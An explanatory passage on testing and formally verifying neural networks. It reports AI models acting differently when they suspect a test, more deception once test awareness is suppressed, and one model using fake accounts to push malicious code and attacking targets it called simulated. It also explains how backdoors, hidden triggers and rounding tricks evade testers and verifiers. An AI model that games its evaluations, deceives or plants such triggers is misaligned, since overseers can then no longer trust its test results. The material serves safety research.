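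A trained network also has no trusted design that testers could simulate to get the right answers, as they can for a chip. *DeepXplore* instead compares several networks trained for the same task and flags inputs on which they disagree. As Marijan and Gotlieb note, it misses errors that all the networks share. Other tools alter an image and treat the original answer as still correct. Harel-Canada and colleagues found that *DeepXplore* and a similar tool, DeepTest, had turned many road scenes completely white while keeping the original steering angle as the correct answer, so failing such a test does not reveal an error in the network.

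### Testing a copy against the original network

Testing whether a copy of a network still matches the original is a different problem. The copy may differ because a memory chip has a stuck bit, a weight changed in storage, or someone tampered with the file. The original network serves the same purpose as the design in chip testing, since running it gives the expected output for every test. The weights also provide a list of places where the copy could be wrong. Anyone who can read the stored weights can compare them with the originals, but tests are useful when the copy is inside a chip or on someone else's server.

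The small network has 15 weights, one of which is 0. Suppose a fault makes one of the other 14 read as 0, and the tester can see the exact values of D, E and F. The inputs (0, 1) and (0, −1) detect ten of the 14 faults, or 71%. They miss both weights on x, the weight 3 from A to E and the weight −7 from B to D. Two better inputs detect all 14:

| Input (x, y) | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
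| (0.1, 0.5) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.7 |
| (2.125, −1) | 7.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 34.5 | 0.5 |

Both pairs of inputs have 100% neuron coverage, so the measure can't distinguish them. The second pair is better because both tests keep all three outputs above zero, where a change can show, and together they use every weight. If the outputs are exact, these two tests detect any change to any single weight, however small, so they form a complete test set for the fault model "one weight has changed".

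The guarantee depends on what the tester can see. If the tester can see only which of the copy's outputs D, E and F is largest, the same two tests detect just two of the 14 faults for certain, and a third fault produces a tie. The tester then needs inputs on which two outputs are nearly equal, so that a small change reverses their order.

Tests can also miss a fault because of rounding. In the usual 32-bit format, flipping the highest exponent bit of a weight of 0.5 changes it to about 1.7 × 10^38, and almost any test that uses the weight will expose this fault. Flipping the last bit changes the weight by only 0.00000006, which ordinary rounding may hide.

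The tests were complete only for changes to one weight, so an attacker can evade them by changing several at once. In neuron C, for example, changing the weight on x from −1 to 0 and the weight on y from 1 to 0.8 leaves the results of both tests the same, but changes the outputs on the input (−1, 0) from 1, 0 and 9 to three zeros. A tester who fears tampering should therefore keep the test inputs secret or choose new ones each time.

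Developers often change every weight on purpose. To fit a network onto a phone, they may quantise it, which means storing its weights with fewer bits, for example 16 instead of 32. Xie and colleagues also used *DeepHunter* to look for inputs on which the quantised version fails. A list of single faults no longer describes what could go wrong, so the search can find differences from the original network but doesn't prove that there are none. Testers can still compare the quantised network's answers with the original's, a reference they usually lack when testing a newly trained network.

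A perfect copy reproduces the original's mistakes. If the original detector misses grey objects on gravel, a copy that also misses them will pass all these tests, just as a Pentium with the faulty division table would have passed its manufacturing tests.

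## Errors that tests of behaviour cannot detect

A network can pass every test and still misbehave whenever its input meets a condition, called a hidden trigger, that the tests never included. The trigger may be a secret phrase that somebody planted, or it may be something ordinary, such as snow for a self-driving car whose developers tested it only in sunshine. Since 2022 several papers have proved that black-box tests can miss hidden triggers. The proofs rest on very different assumptions, and in some cases the conclusion follows largely from those assumptions.

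### Triggers that are rare in tests and common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) studies models whose behaviour depends on a condition that is rare in testing but common in use. The snowy road is one of its examples. In another, a developer tests a chatbot on prompts that contain hardly any abusive language, but some users send almost entirely abusive prompts. Neither case requires an attacker or a deceptive model.

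The result uses four symbols:

- ε is the chance that a test input meets the trigger condition.
- δ is the chance that an input in real use meets it, which is larger than ε.
- L is the difference between the average loss on triggered inputs and on all others, where loss is a harm score from 0 to 1. If the model does harm on every triggered input and on no other, L is 1.
- m is the number of tests.

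The tester draws m inputs at random from the test distribution and uses the results to estimate the average loss in real use. Srivastava proves that, whatever method the tester uses, there is a model for which the estimate is off on average by at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

If mε is no more than 1/6, this is at least 5δL/24, or about 0.21δL.

Statisticians call the proof a two-point argument because it considers only two models, a safe one and another that is identical to it except on triggered inputs.

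1. With probability at least (1 − ε)^m, none of the test inputs meets the condition. The two models then behave identically in the tests, so the tester has no basis for giving them different estimates.
2. In real use, their average losses differ by at least δL.
3. A single estimate can't be on the right side of the midpoint for both models. For one of them it is on the wrong side, and so off by at least δL/2.
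4. If either model is equally likely, the estimate is on the wrong side half the time. The average error is then at least δL/4, multiplied by the probability from step 1.

The constant 5/24 is 1/4 times 5/6. The 5/6 arises because (1 − ε)^m is always at least 1 − mε, which is at least 5/6 when mε is at most 1/6. The constant could be twice as large, because Step 4 counts only the error on the wrong side, but the errors for the two models always add up to at least δL and so average at least δL/2.

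Suppose that one test prompt in 10,000 contains the trigger, that one real prompt in 20 does, and that the model gives a harmful answer exactly when it sees the trigger. Then δL is 0.05. For a test set of 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, the formula gives an average error of at least 1.2 percentage points. The model has a 95% chance of passing all 520 tests. If it does, the tester would conclude with 95% confidence that its harm rate is below 0.57%, although the rate in real use is 5%.

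More tests eventually help. The bound falls to 0.46 percentage points after 10,000 tests and 0.06 after 30,000, so the theorem matters mainly for test sets that are small compared with 1/ε.

Drawing the prompts from real use helps much more. In the example, 520 real prompts would contain the trigger about 26 times. But a developer often can't get such prompts before release, and last year's prompts may not resemble next year's.

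The theorem also assumes that adding the trigger does not change the model's answers to other inputs. If it changed them even slightly, a tester might notice the change without ever testing the trigger.

### Testers who choose their questions

A red team picks each prompt in the light of the earlier replies. Srivastava has a second theorem for testers like this, but its strength changed between versions. Srivastava's abstract of 19 February 2026 gives a minimum error of δL/16, which would be 0.31 percentage points in the example. The full text, dated a day later, proves only

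(εL/4)(1 − mε),

which is at least 7εL/32 when mε is no more than 1/8. In the example, that is about 0.002 percentage points, more than 100 times smaller. The minimum now depends on how rare the trigger is in tests, and no longer on how common it is in use.

The bound is weaker because of how the proof handles testers who use earlier results to choose their next query. It assumes the trigger condition is picked at random, so every new query has the same chance ε of meeting it, whatever the tester has learned so far. The chance of a hit in m queries is then at most mε. But a condition spread at random over all possible inputs is, on average, as rare in real use as in the tests, so δ can't be much larger than ε.

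A large gap is possible again if someone outside the test knows the trigger and the tester doesn't, as with a secret password in a login program. Srivastava proves that even when every input in real use meets the trigger condition, so that δ is 1, a tester with realistic computing power can't do noticeably better than guessing whether the model is safe. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption, and the result holds only if the tester has no way to compute which inputs meet the condition.

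All these bounds concern the worst model that fits the assumptions. Srivastava says they don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such triggers.

### Models that pass the same tests

Passing a test narrows down what a model could be. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) gives conditions under which tests cannot narrow the possibilities to one. Its theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour in only finitely many situations, that the possible models include some that react to signs of being tested, and that at least two of the possible models behave identically in all the tested situations but differently elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no test of behaviour in those situations can reveal which of these models the evaluator has.

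The theorem depends almost entirely on its third assumption, that two models can behave identically on every test but differ elsewhere. If such a pair exists, the tests can't tell the two models apart. No such pair exists for a black box known to compute a straight line, but it is hard to deny that one exists for a large language model. Santos-Grueiro calls the theorem conditional and supports the assumption by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, that complied when a prompt openly signalled an evaluation and behaved differently when the prompt only implied one.

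A certificate also needs less than the theorem rules out, since it is enough that every model that could have passed is safe.

In a toy example from Santos-Grueiro, simulated agents cross a bridge over lava. The bridge has blue guardrails in all 1,000 test layouts, but they are missing half the time in use. One agent avoids the lava with or without guardrails. A second steers by the guardrails and fails without them. A third takes the careful route when it sees plenty of guardrails and otherwise cuts a corner to save steps. All three get the same test results, even though the second is only fragile and the third follows a different aim when the guardrails that signal a test are missing.

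The obvious remedy is to remove the guardrails from some of the tests, or more generally to make tests look like real use. Santos-Grueiro proves a bound on how well this works. Let I be the information that everything the model can observe carries about whether it is in a test, measured in natural units. The probability of any behaviour can then differ between tests and use by at most

√(2I).

Suppose the best possible judge, with access to all the model's inputs, could tell tests from real use only 55% of the time. If some behaviour were more than 10 percentage points more common in one than in the other, the judge could use it to do better than 55%. So the difference is at most 10 points, which matches the formula.

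Limiting the gap to ten percentage points is of little use if the acceptable harm rate is one in 1,000. For the gap to stay below 0.1 percentage points, even the best judge could be right no more than 50.05% of the time.

### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Cryptography gives a much stronger result when the trainer is dishonest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company returns a model that works well, but the company also keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by changing the application slightly.

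Their theorem states that if secure digital signatures exist, a trainer can do this to any classifier, and no efficient (polynomial-time) algorithm without the key can find even one input on which the altered model and the honest one differ. The theorem does not cover a tester who could try every input. In the copied network of the previous section, comparison with the original on two inputs exposed a change to any single weight, but here an efficient tester who can also query the honest model still cannot find a difference.

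Nobody has proved that secure digital signatures exist, but software updates and bank transfers already depend on them.

The theorem doesn't affect statistical guarantees for ordinary use. If nobody can find a triggered input without the key, random applications will practically never contain one, so the error rate measured for honest customers is as reliable as it would be for an honestly trained model. But black-box tests can't give the bank a guarantee for every input, or for customers who have bought help from the trainer.

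Under further cryptographic assumptions, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that in two simple kinds of model, one of them a ReLU network with a single hidden layer, the trigger can stay hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The result also affects robustness certificates. If a trainer can hide such a trigger in a method that normally produces perfectly robust classifiers, then no efficient algorithm, including a formal verifier, can tell a robust classifier from one in which a small change to any input can flip the answer.

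### Making triggers harmless, or learning what they are

A client who can't find a trigger may still be able to disable it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss three ways to do this and the weaknesses of each. The client could demand a proof that the trainer ran the agreed procedure correctly, using random numbers that the trainer didn't choose. Producing the proof takes far more computation than the training, and it doesn't help a client who relies on the trainer's expertise to design the procedure. The client could train the model a little further to try to disrupt the trigger, but Goldwasser and colleagues show that their black-box triggers can survive this. Or the client could add random noise to every input, as in randomised smoothing, but this works only if there is a known limit on how far a triggered input differs from an ordinary one.

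In 2025 Goldwasser and other co-authors went further and used self-correction to remove triggers from certain simple models without detecting them.

In research on language models, attackers usually install triggers by putting mislabelled examples into the training data. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that triggers of this kind can't have cryptographic protection. The model learned from labelled examples which inputs are triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the same rule by running the same training procedure. If the rule were too hard for the defender to learn, it would also have been too hard for the model, and the attack would have failed.

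Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction improved together with more examples when the rule was easy to learn, but both stayed at chance when the rule was designed to be hard.

The proof assumes that the defender has full access to the model, knows the training procedure and holds a representative sample of inputs, each marked as triggered or not. Kaneko suggests that such samples come from red teaming or from investigating an incident, which means that somebody has already noticed the trigger. The paper distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from discovering that there is one. It also excludes triggers that enter through the weights or the randomness of training, so it doesn't contradict Goldwasser and colleagues.

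### Probes of a model's internal activity

Srivastava's own way round the black-box limits is a probe, a classifier that reads a model's internal activity and guesses whether the trigger condition is present. Let α₁ be the share of triggered inputs on which the probe gives an alarm, and α₀ the share of other inputs on which it gives none. Its quality is

γ = α₀ + α₁ − 1,

which is 0 for pure guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. If the probe gives an alarm on a share q of inputs from real use, the share that are really triggered is

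p = [q − (1 − α₀)] / γ.

A probe that is right 90% of the time on both triggered and untriggered inputs has γ = 0.8. If it flags 14% of real inputs, the share that are triggered is (0.14 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 5%.

To estimate the average loss in use to within ε_R, with a chance η of failing, Srivastava gives a sufficient sample size of

[18 / (γ²ε_R²)] ln(12/η).

This probe would need about 1.5 million inputs from real use, and as many from the test distribution, to keep its error within one percentage point at 95% confidence.

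The formula corrects for inputs that the probe misjudges, but the correction is wrong. If a model does harm on exactly the 5% of inputs that are triggered, the corrected estimate from the same probe would be −1.4% instead of 5%, even with unlimited data. The formula for p is correct, and by the same kind of calculation, about 29,000 real inputs are enough to estimate p to within a percentage point.

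Even so, measuring α₁ requires a supply of inputs known to be triggered, and the tester also needs a sample from real use. A tester with a sample from real use and a reliable judge can skip the probe and count the harmful answers, which takes about 18,400 inputs for the same precision. A probe is probably most useful where the harm is hard to see in the output.

### How often models recognise a test

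Santos-Grueiro calls a model evaluation-aware if its behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. AI companies often use the term more loosely, for any model that recognises a test, even if it behaves no differently.

Models now very often recognise that they may be in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended.

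A model that considers whether it is being tested may not believe that it is, and it might raise the same suspicion in real use. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that six models in an OpenAI study mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real programming work. So these models raised the suspicion far more often when they were being tested, though not only then.

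Counting how often models write that they are being tested may underestimate how often they are aware of it. Anthropic said the earlier Mythos 5 had significant awareness of tests but did not always voice it. Models are also getting better at reasoning without writing anything. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) reports that AISI found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about six minutes.

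Testers have tried to find out which features of a test let models recognise it. In earlier work, UK AISI summarised tasks from its own staff's use of a coding agent and ran them in its test environment. If a model still flags such a task as a possible test, the cause is probably the simulated surroundings rather than the task. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify as artificial.

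### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model's ability to recognise tests undermines the results only if it changes how the model behaves. Suppose a model passes 1,000 tests and suspects a test in 960 of them. If suspicion makes no difference to its behaviour, all 1,000 tests can be used to estimate the harm rate, which is below 0.3% with 95% confidence. If the model might behave well only when it suspects a test, the other 40 are the only evidence of how it behaves the rest of the time, and the bound rises to about 7%. The evidence would be weaker still if the model suspected a test in some of those 40 without showing it.

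There is some evidence that suspicion does affect what Mythos 5.2 does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's system card, the report that accompanied the model's release. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour and, in 43% of the transcripts, linked a sense of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. AISI's 96% comes from a different measurement on different tests, so the gap between it and the 43% doesn't show how often recognition is harmless. Anthropic acknowledges that awareness of tests affects its confidence in the model's safety, but cheema objects that the company barely estimates whether the awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

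Researchers can suppress the internal activity that goes with being tested to check directly whether it affects a model's behaviour. When Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4.7, deception rose by more than it had in earlier models. This suggests that the ordinary tests made the model look somewhat more honest than it is, though suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways.

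OpenAI found the opposite in a test of whether models respect warnings while they work. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The model's interpretation of the test's purpose mattered most. It succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where it correctly took the purpose to be respecting warnings, but in 22.8% of those where it took the purpose to be resisting malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because it mistook the warnings for those instructions. These are correlations, and Infobae adds that the test cases only approximately matched real ones. But OpenAI also found that models with better test scores tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for comparing models even though it underestimated their success rates.

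Outside testers face the same uncertainty. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for developers, examined an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model's output expressed so much suspicion of being tested that Apollo doubted that its tests had provided much evidence, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*. UK AISI found that two later Claude models never spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they had detected the test.

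The same doubt applies to comparisons between old and new models. In July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project during an AISI test of its hacking skills. Newer models behaved better when testers recreated the situation. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from greater awareness of being tested.

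A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a poor reason to discount a failed test, however. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that in simulated replays the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It had reasoned the same way in the original incident, where the people were real. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model has written that nothing in the test is real.

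## How formal verification of a neural network works

A network's weights determine its output for every input, including inputs that nobody has tried. A verifier is a program that reads the weights and tries to prove a statement about all the inputs in a set at once. In 2017 the state of the art was verifying a network with 300 neurons. By 2026 verifiers could prove some statements about a network with 138 million weights. For large language models, the strongest results cover one prompt at a time.

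### The three possible answers

A verifier takes a network, a set of inputs and a property that the outputs should have. For example, the network might label photographs. The input set could contain every image that differs from one photograph of a cat by at most 2 brightness levels at each pixel, and the property could be that "cat" gets the highest score.

The verifier looks for an input in the set whose output breaks the property. Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues distinguish three results in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models*. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, it has proved the property. If it finds one, that input is a counterexample and the property is false. Otherwise it gives no answer, often because it ran out of time. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof that none exists is much harder, as is checking a proof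 that no test can detect a given chip fault.

A sound verifier never reports a false property as proved. A complete verifier settles every question if it has enough time. Either quality is easy to achieve without the other. A program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for a counterexample and reports the property as proved whenever it finds none is complete but unsound, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. Soundness matters more for certification because an unsound verifier may certify a bad network, whereas an incomplete one may fail to certify a good one.

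### Bounds and cases

Consider a network with two inputs and two neurons:

y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁).

Both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and we want to prove that y is at most 1.

The method that needs the least computation is interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for each neuron. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so the first neuron's output lies between 0 and 1. The same is true of the second neuron, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose. For y to reach 2, the first neuron would need x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, while the second would need x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1. The method doesn't rule this out because it keeps a separate range for each neuron and doesn't track how their outputs are related.

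Splitting the problem into two cases restores the connection. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the second neuron is off and y = x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₁ < x₂, the first neuron is off and y = x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so this proves the property.

A third method, linear relaxation, avoids the split by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that lie above and below it. If z is between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive, then

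ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so each neuron's output is at most (z + 1)/2. Adding the two bounds gives

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 = 1.

The inputs cancel because the bounds are still formulas in x₁ and x₂. Any slope between 0 and 1 is valid for the lower line, and modern verifiers adjust the slopes to get the tightest bound.

Linear relaxation isn't always this precise. Suppose the second neuron computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) instead. The true maximum of y is still 1. Intervals again give 2, while the straight lines give y ≤ x₁ + 1/2, which is at most 1.5. Branch-and-bound combines the straight lines with splitting:

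1. Split on the second neuron. If it is off, the line for the first neuron gives y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2, which is at most 1. This case needs no more work.
2. If the second neuron is on, the bound is (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + x₁ + x₂ − 1, which reaches 1.5 at x₁ = x₂ = 1. Split this case on the first neuron.
3. With both neurons on, y = 2x₁ − 1. With only the second on, y = x₁ + x₂ − 1. Neither can exceed 1.

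The verifier checked three cases instead of all four on/off combinations. With n neurons there can be up to 2^n combinations, so a good verifier has to rule out large groups of them early. Given enough time, it can fix every neuron as on or off, leaving only linear formulas, which it can solve exactly. This makes branch-and-bound complete for ReLU networks, apart from rounding errors.

Smaller input sets are easier to verify. If x₁ is between 0.8 and 1 and x₂ is between 0 and 0.2, the first neuron of the original network is always on and the second is always off. Intervals alone then give the exact range of y, from 0.6 to 1. For networks with few inputs, verifiers therefore often split the set of inputs into smaller boxes instead of splitting on neurons.

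### Reluplex and the collision-avoidance networks

Before 2017, dedicated verifiers could handle only very small networks, such as ones with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extended the simplex method, a standard way of solving systems of linear inequalities, to networks with ReLU. The program gives each neuron two variables, one for its value before ReLU and one for its value after. While searching for a counterexample, it temporarily allows the two values to be inconsistent with ReLU, then fixes the inconsistencies one by one. It considers the cases where a neuron is on and off separately only when it has to, which for many neurons is never.

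Katz and colleagues tried their method on 45 networks from an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLU neurons. It takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and advises either a turn or "clear of conflict", meaning the aircraft can keep its course. In principle, 300 neurons have about 2 × 10^90 combinations of on and off. They nevertheless proved several properties, including that the network always advises "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away.

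The original tests took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The same networks are now a routine exercise in VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions with a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 properties and finding counterexamples to the other 47.

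Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The argument resembles the one for chip faults, but turns a logical formula into a network instead of a circuit. Suppose one condition in the formula is "a or b or not c", where each variable is 0 or 1. The neuron ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 0 if the condition holds and 1 if it fails. A network with one such neuron for each condition can add up the failures, and a few more neurons can detect inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that the total is never 0 when every input is 0 or 1 then means proving that no assignment satisfies the formula.

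VNN-COMP includes 100 networks of this kind, built from random formulas with up to 100 variables. Four programs solved all of them, so NP-completeness doesn't make every such problem hard in practice.

### The 2026 competition

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. The 2026 competition had 13 programs, and its main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The people who propose the questions set the time limits, and the organisers run every program on rented computers of similar cost. A program earns 10 points for a correct answer and loses 150 for a wrong one.

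The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and runs on a graphics processor. It proved 1,982 properties (59%), refuted 1,182 (35%), gave one wrong answer and left 208 questions (6%) unanswered. The table gives its results on some of the question sets.

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
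| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic signs, weights of ±1 | 0.9–1.8 million | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The overall percentages depend heavily on which questions people submit. The sentence classifiers supply 56% of the refuted properties, and some of the people submitting questions deliberately leave out easy ones. The number of parameters is also a poor guide to difficulty. The program settled every question about VGG-16, though some of those questions allow only a single pixel to change. It failed to settle more than a third of the questions about transformers with less than a thousandth as many parameters.

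The program ACT claimed to have proved all 200 transformer properties, 77 more than the winner. But the proposers of this question set had removed nearly all the properties for which they could find a counterexample, so a false proof would probably go unnoticed. ACT was also penalised for ten incorrect or unsupported answers on other question sets.

A sound method can still be implemented incorrectly. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, had 94 such penalties. Vibecheck, which finished second and had none, was written in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. Ladner and colleagues want verifiers to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check, as some logic solvers already do.

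### Robustness near one input

Most published proofs about image classifiers concern local robustness. A classifier is locally robust at an image x* if it gives the same label to x* and every image whose pixel values all lie within a limit ε of those in x*. Typical limits are 1/255, 2/255 and 8/255 of full brightness, or 1, 2 and 8 brightness levels.

Such a set is too large to test exhaustively. A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, and each can take five values within 2 levels of the original, which gives about 10^2147 images. To a person, they all look like the same photograph. As with randomised smoothing, a second photograph of the same cat would almost certainly lie outside the set, and the label the proof covers could be wrong.

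Nobody has a precise definition of "all realistic photographs of cats" to give to a verifier. ACAS Xu hardly has this problem, since its five inputs are physical quantities and a simple range for each covers a whole class of encounters. Some of the control systems in VNN-COMP have only two to six inputs, and the verifier covers every state within the stated limits.

One way to describe realistic images is to use a second network that generates them. In one set of problems, a generator slants a handwritten digit, and the verifier has to prove or refute that a classifier still reads the digit correctly. Several programs solved all 72 problems, proving the property in 64 and refuting it in eight. The proofs cover every image the generator can make from the permitted settings, but they don't show that real handwriting varies the same way.

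For the sentence classifiers, the input set is a box in a 30-dimensional space, drawn around the numerical codes for a sentence and its rewordings. The box may leave out other rewordings, and it contains points that correspond to no sentence. A counterexample may be one of those points, so refuting the property does not always show that a user could type something that fools the classifier.

### Exact proofs and rounded arithmetic

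Most verifiers prove properties of a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but computers round their results. In the common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0, because the format can't represent 2^24 + 1. In the 64-bit format, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters. If the computer subtracts 2^24 before it adds 1, both formats give the right answer, 1.

Someone could use this to deceive a verifier. Suppose a network computes s = (2^24 + 1) − 2^24 and adds 1,000 × (1 − s) to its output y. In exact arithmetic, s is 1, so the added term is zero and a verifier can still prove that y is at most 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, s is 0, so every output is 1,000 too high.

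Szász and colleagues exploited such differences by building networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or the order of operations on the machine that runs them. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. They describe an earlier attack by Jia and Rinard (2021) as more limited, because it works only if the verifier and the deployed network use different precision.

Using a more precise verifier doesn't solve the problem, because the proof would still describe the network in exact arithmetic, not the network that runs. Graphics processors may also add numbers in an order that changes from run to run. A proof that holds in practice would have to cover every possible order, which Szász and colleagues argue takes much more computation. They know of no existing verifier that is sound for such machines. They suggest using fixed-point arithmetic instead, because its rounding error has a known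 limit.

A few ordinary tests on the real machine would expose the crude example, because every output there is wrong. For an honestly trained network, the main danger is probably an output so close to the limit that a small rounding error changes the answer. This problem also arose in VNN-COMP, whose old rules allowed a small tolerance when checking counterexamples. One program could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026 a counterexample must meet the input conditions exactly. The organisers recompute its output with one fixed version of the software, and an output that meets the conditions only within a small tolerance can't overturn another program's proof.

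### Transformers and language models

Modern language models are transformers, which multiply internal signals by each other and use smooth functions such as the exponential. Fixing some neurons as on or off therefore doesn't reduce a transformer to linear formulas. Verifiers can still bound each curve with straight lines above and below it and split its range into pieces, but the bounds tend to be looser.

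The transformers in VNN-COMP are also heavily simplified. They have two or three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with another that is easier to verify. They label only about 60% of ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. The winning verifier proved 123 of the 200 properties, which covered changes of one brightness level.

Interpretability research, which tries to work out what algorithm a network has learned, might allow shorter proofs. The first network in this section computes the distance between x₁ and x₂. Anyone who notices this can prove in one line that y is at most 1, because two numbers between 0 and 1 are never more than 1 apart. This kind of compact proof replaces a search through cases with an understanding of the network. The quality of the proof depends on the quality of that understanding, and any part of the network that the explanation leaves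 out still needs a bound.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends findings about a model's behaviour on one input to a small neighbourhood of that input, and also checks whether the model's final output stays the same. The largest model tested is GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. For changes of up to 0.002, the method certified that the predicted next word or word fragment stayed the same for 20 of 50 samples.

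This method is weaker than a formal proof. With a safety factor of 1.5, it certified 54% of the samples, but some of the certificates were false. A factor of 2 removed all the known false certificates in 450 checks of GPT-2 and a smaller model. Those checks used 150 different samples, so by the rule of three, the share of samples with a false certificate could still be as high as about 2%. It could be higher still, because the researchers looked for errors with random samples and gradient attacks, which can miss counterexamples.

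A verifier can also hold the prompt fixed and study the possible responses. *BEAVER* does this for models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters. Each run of the model gives the exact probability of every possible next word or fragment. The verifier builds a tree of partial responses, always extends the most likely unfinished one, and checks each finished response with a fixed rule or classifier.

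Suppose the acceptable responses found so far have a total probability of 60%, the unacceptable ones have 15%, and unfinished responses have the remaining 25%. The chance of an acceptable response is then between 60% and 85%. This range narrows as the tree grows, and it is valid whenever the program stops. Even 85% is below the 90% that *BEAVER* requires, so the program could already certify this prompt as risky.

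In a test with 300 prompts chosen to provoke toxic language, the method certified 54 as risky and 142 as safe for Qwen3-4B, and left 104 undecided. For Gemma-3-12B, it certified 281 as risky and only one as safe. Each prompt took about two minutes to check. Across the five models, the method certified 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a verifier based on random samples did on the same task.

The responses in these tests were at most 32 words or word fragments long, and longer responses take more computation to verify. The bounds are also much too wide for rare harms. For Qwen3-4B, the lower and upper bounds on the toxicity task averaged 68% and 91%. Proving that harm occurs less than once in a million responses would require checking responses that account for all but a millionth of the total probability. Each certificate covers only one exact prompt, so changing a single word requires a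 new certificate.

### Hidden triggers and training for verification

A trigger that black-box tests miss may be easy to find in the weights. If a network compares its input directly with a secret password, a verifier can read the password from the weights, much as a chip tester can see which input activates a wide AND gate.

An attacker can avoid this by making the network scramble its input with a hash function such as SHA-256 and compare the result with a stored value. A ReLU network can do this because it can imitate any logic circuit. Finding the trigger would mean working backwards through SHA-256, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. The verifier couldn't prove the network safe, because a trigger exists, and would almost certainly run out of time before finding that trigger.

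If no efficient method exists for NP-complete problems, the NP-completeness of verification guarantees only that some networks are hard to verify. An attacker can use cryptography to build such networks on purpose, as Goldwasser and colleagues showed with hidden triggers.

Verifiers can sometimes find counterexamples that are hidden less elaborately. One VNN-COMP question set contains counterexamples planted so that gradient attacks would miss them. A simple program that relied on such an attack found none of them, while α,β-CROWN found 45 in 60 questions. But verifiers differ widely on this task, and the third-place program found only seven.

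The difficulty also depends on how the network is built, even when the function it computes stays the same. A tool called ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more neurons that are on for some inputs in the set and off for others. The verifier then has more cases to consider.

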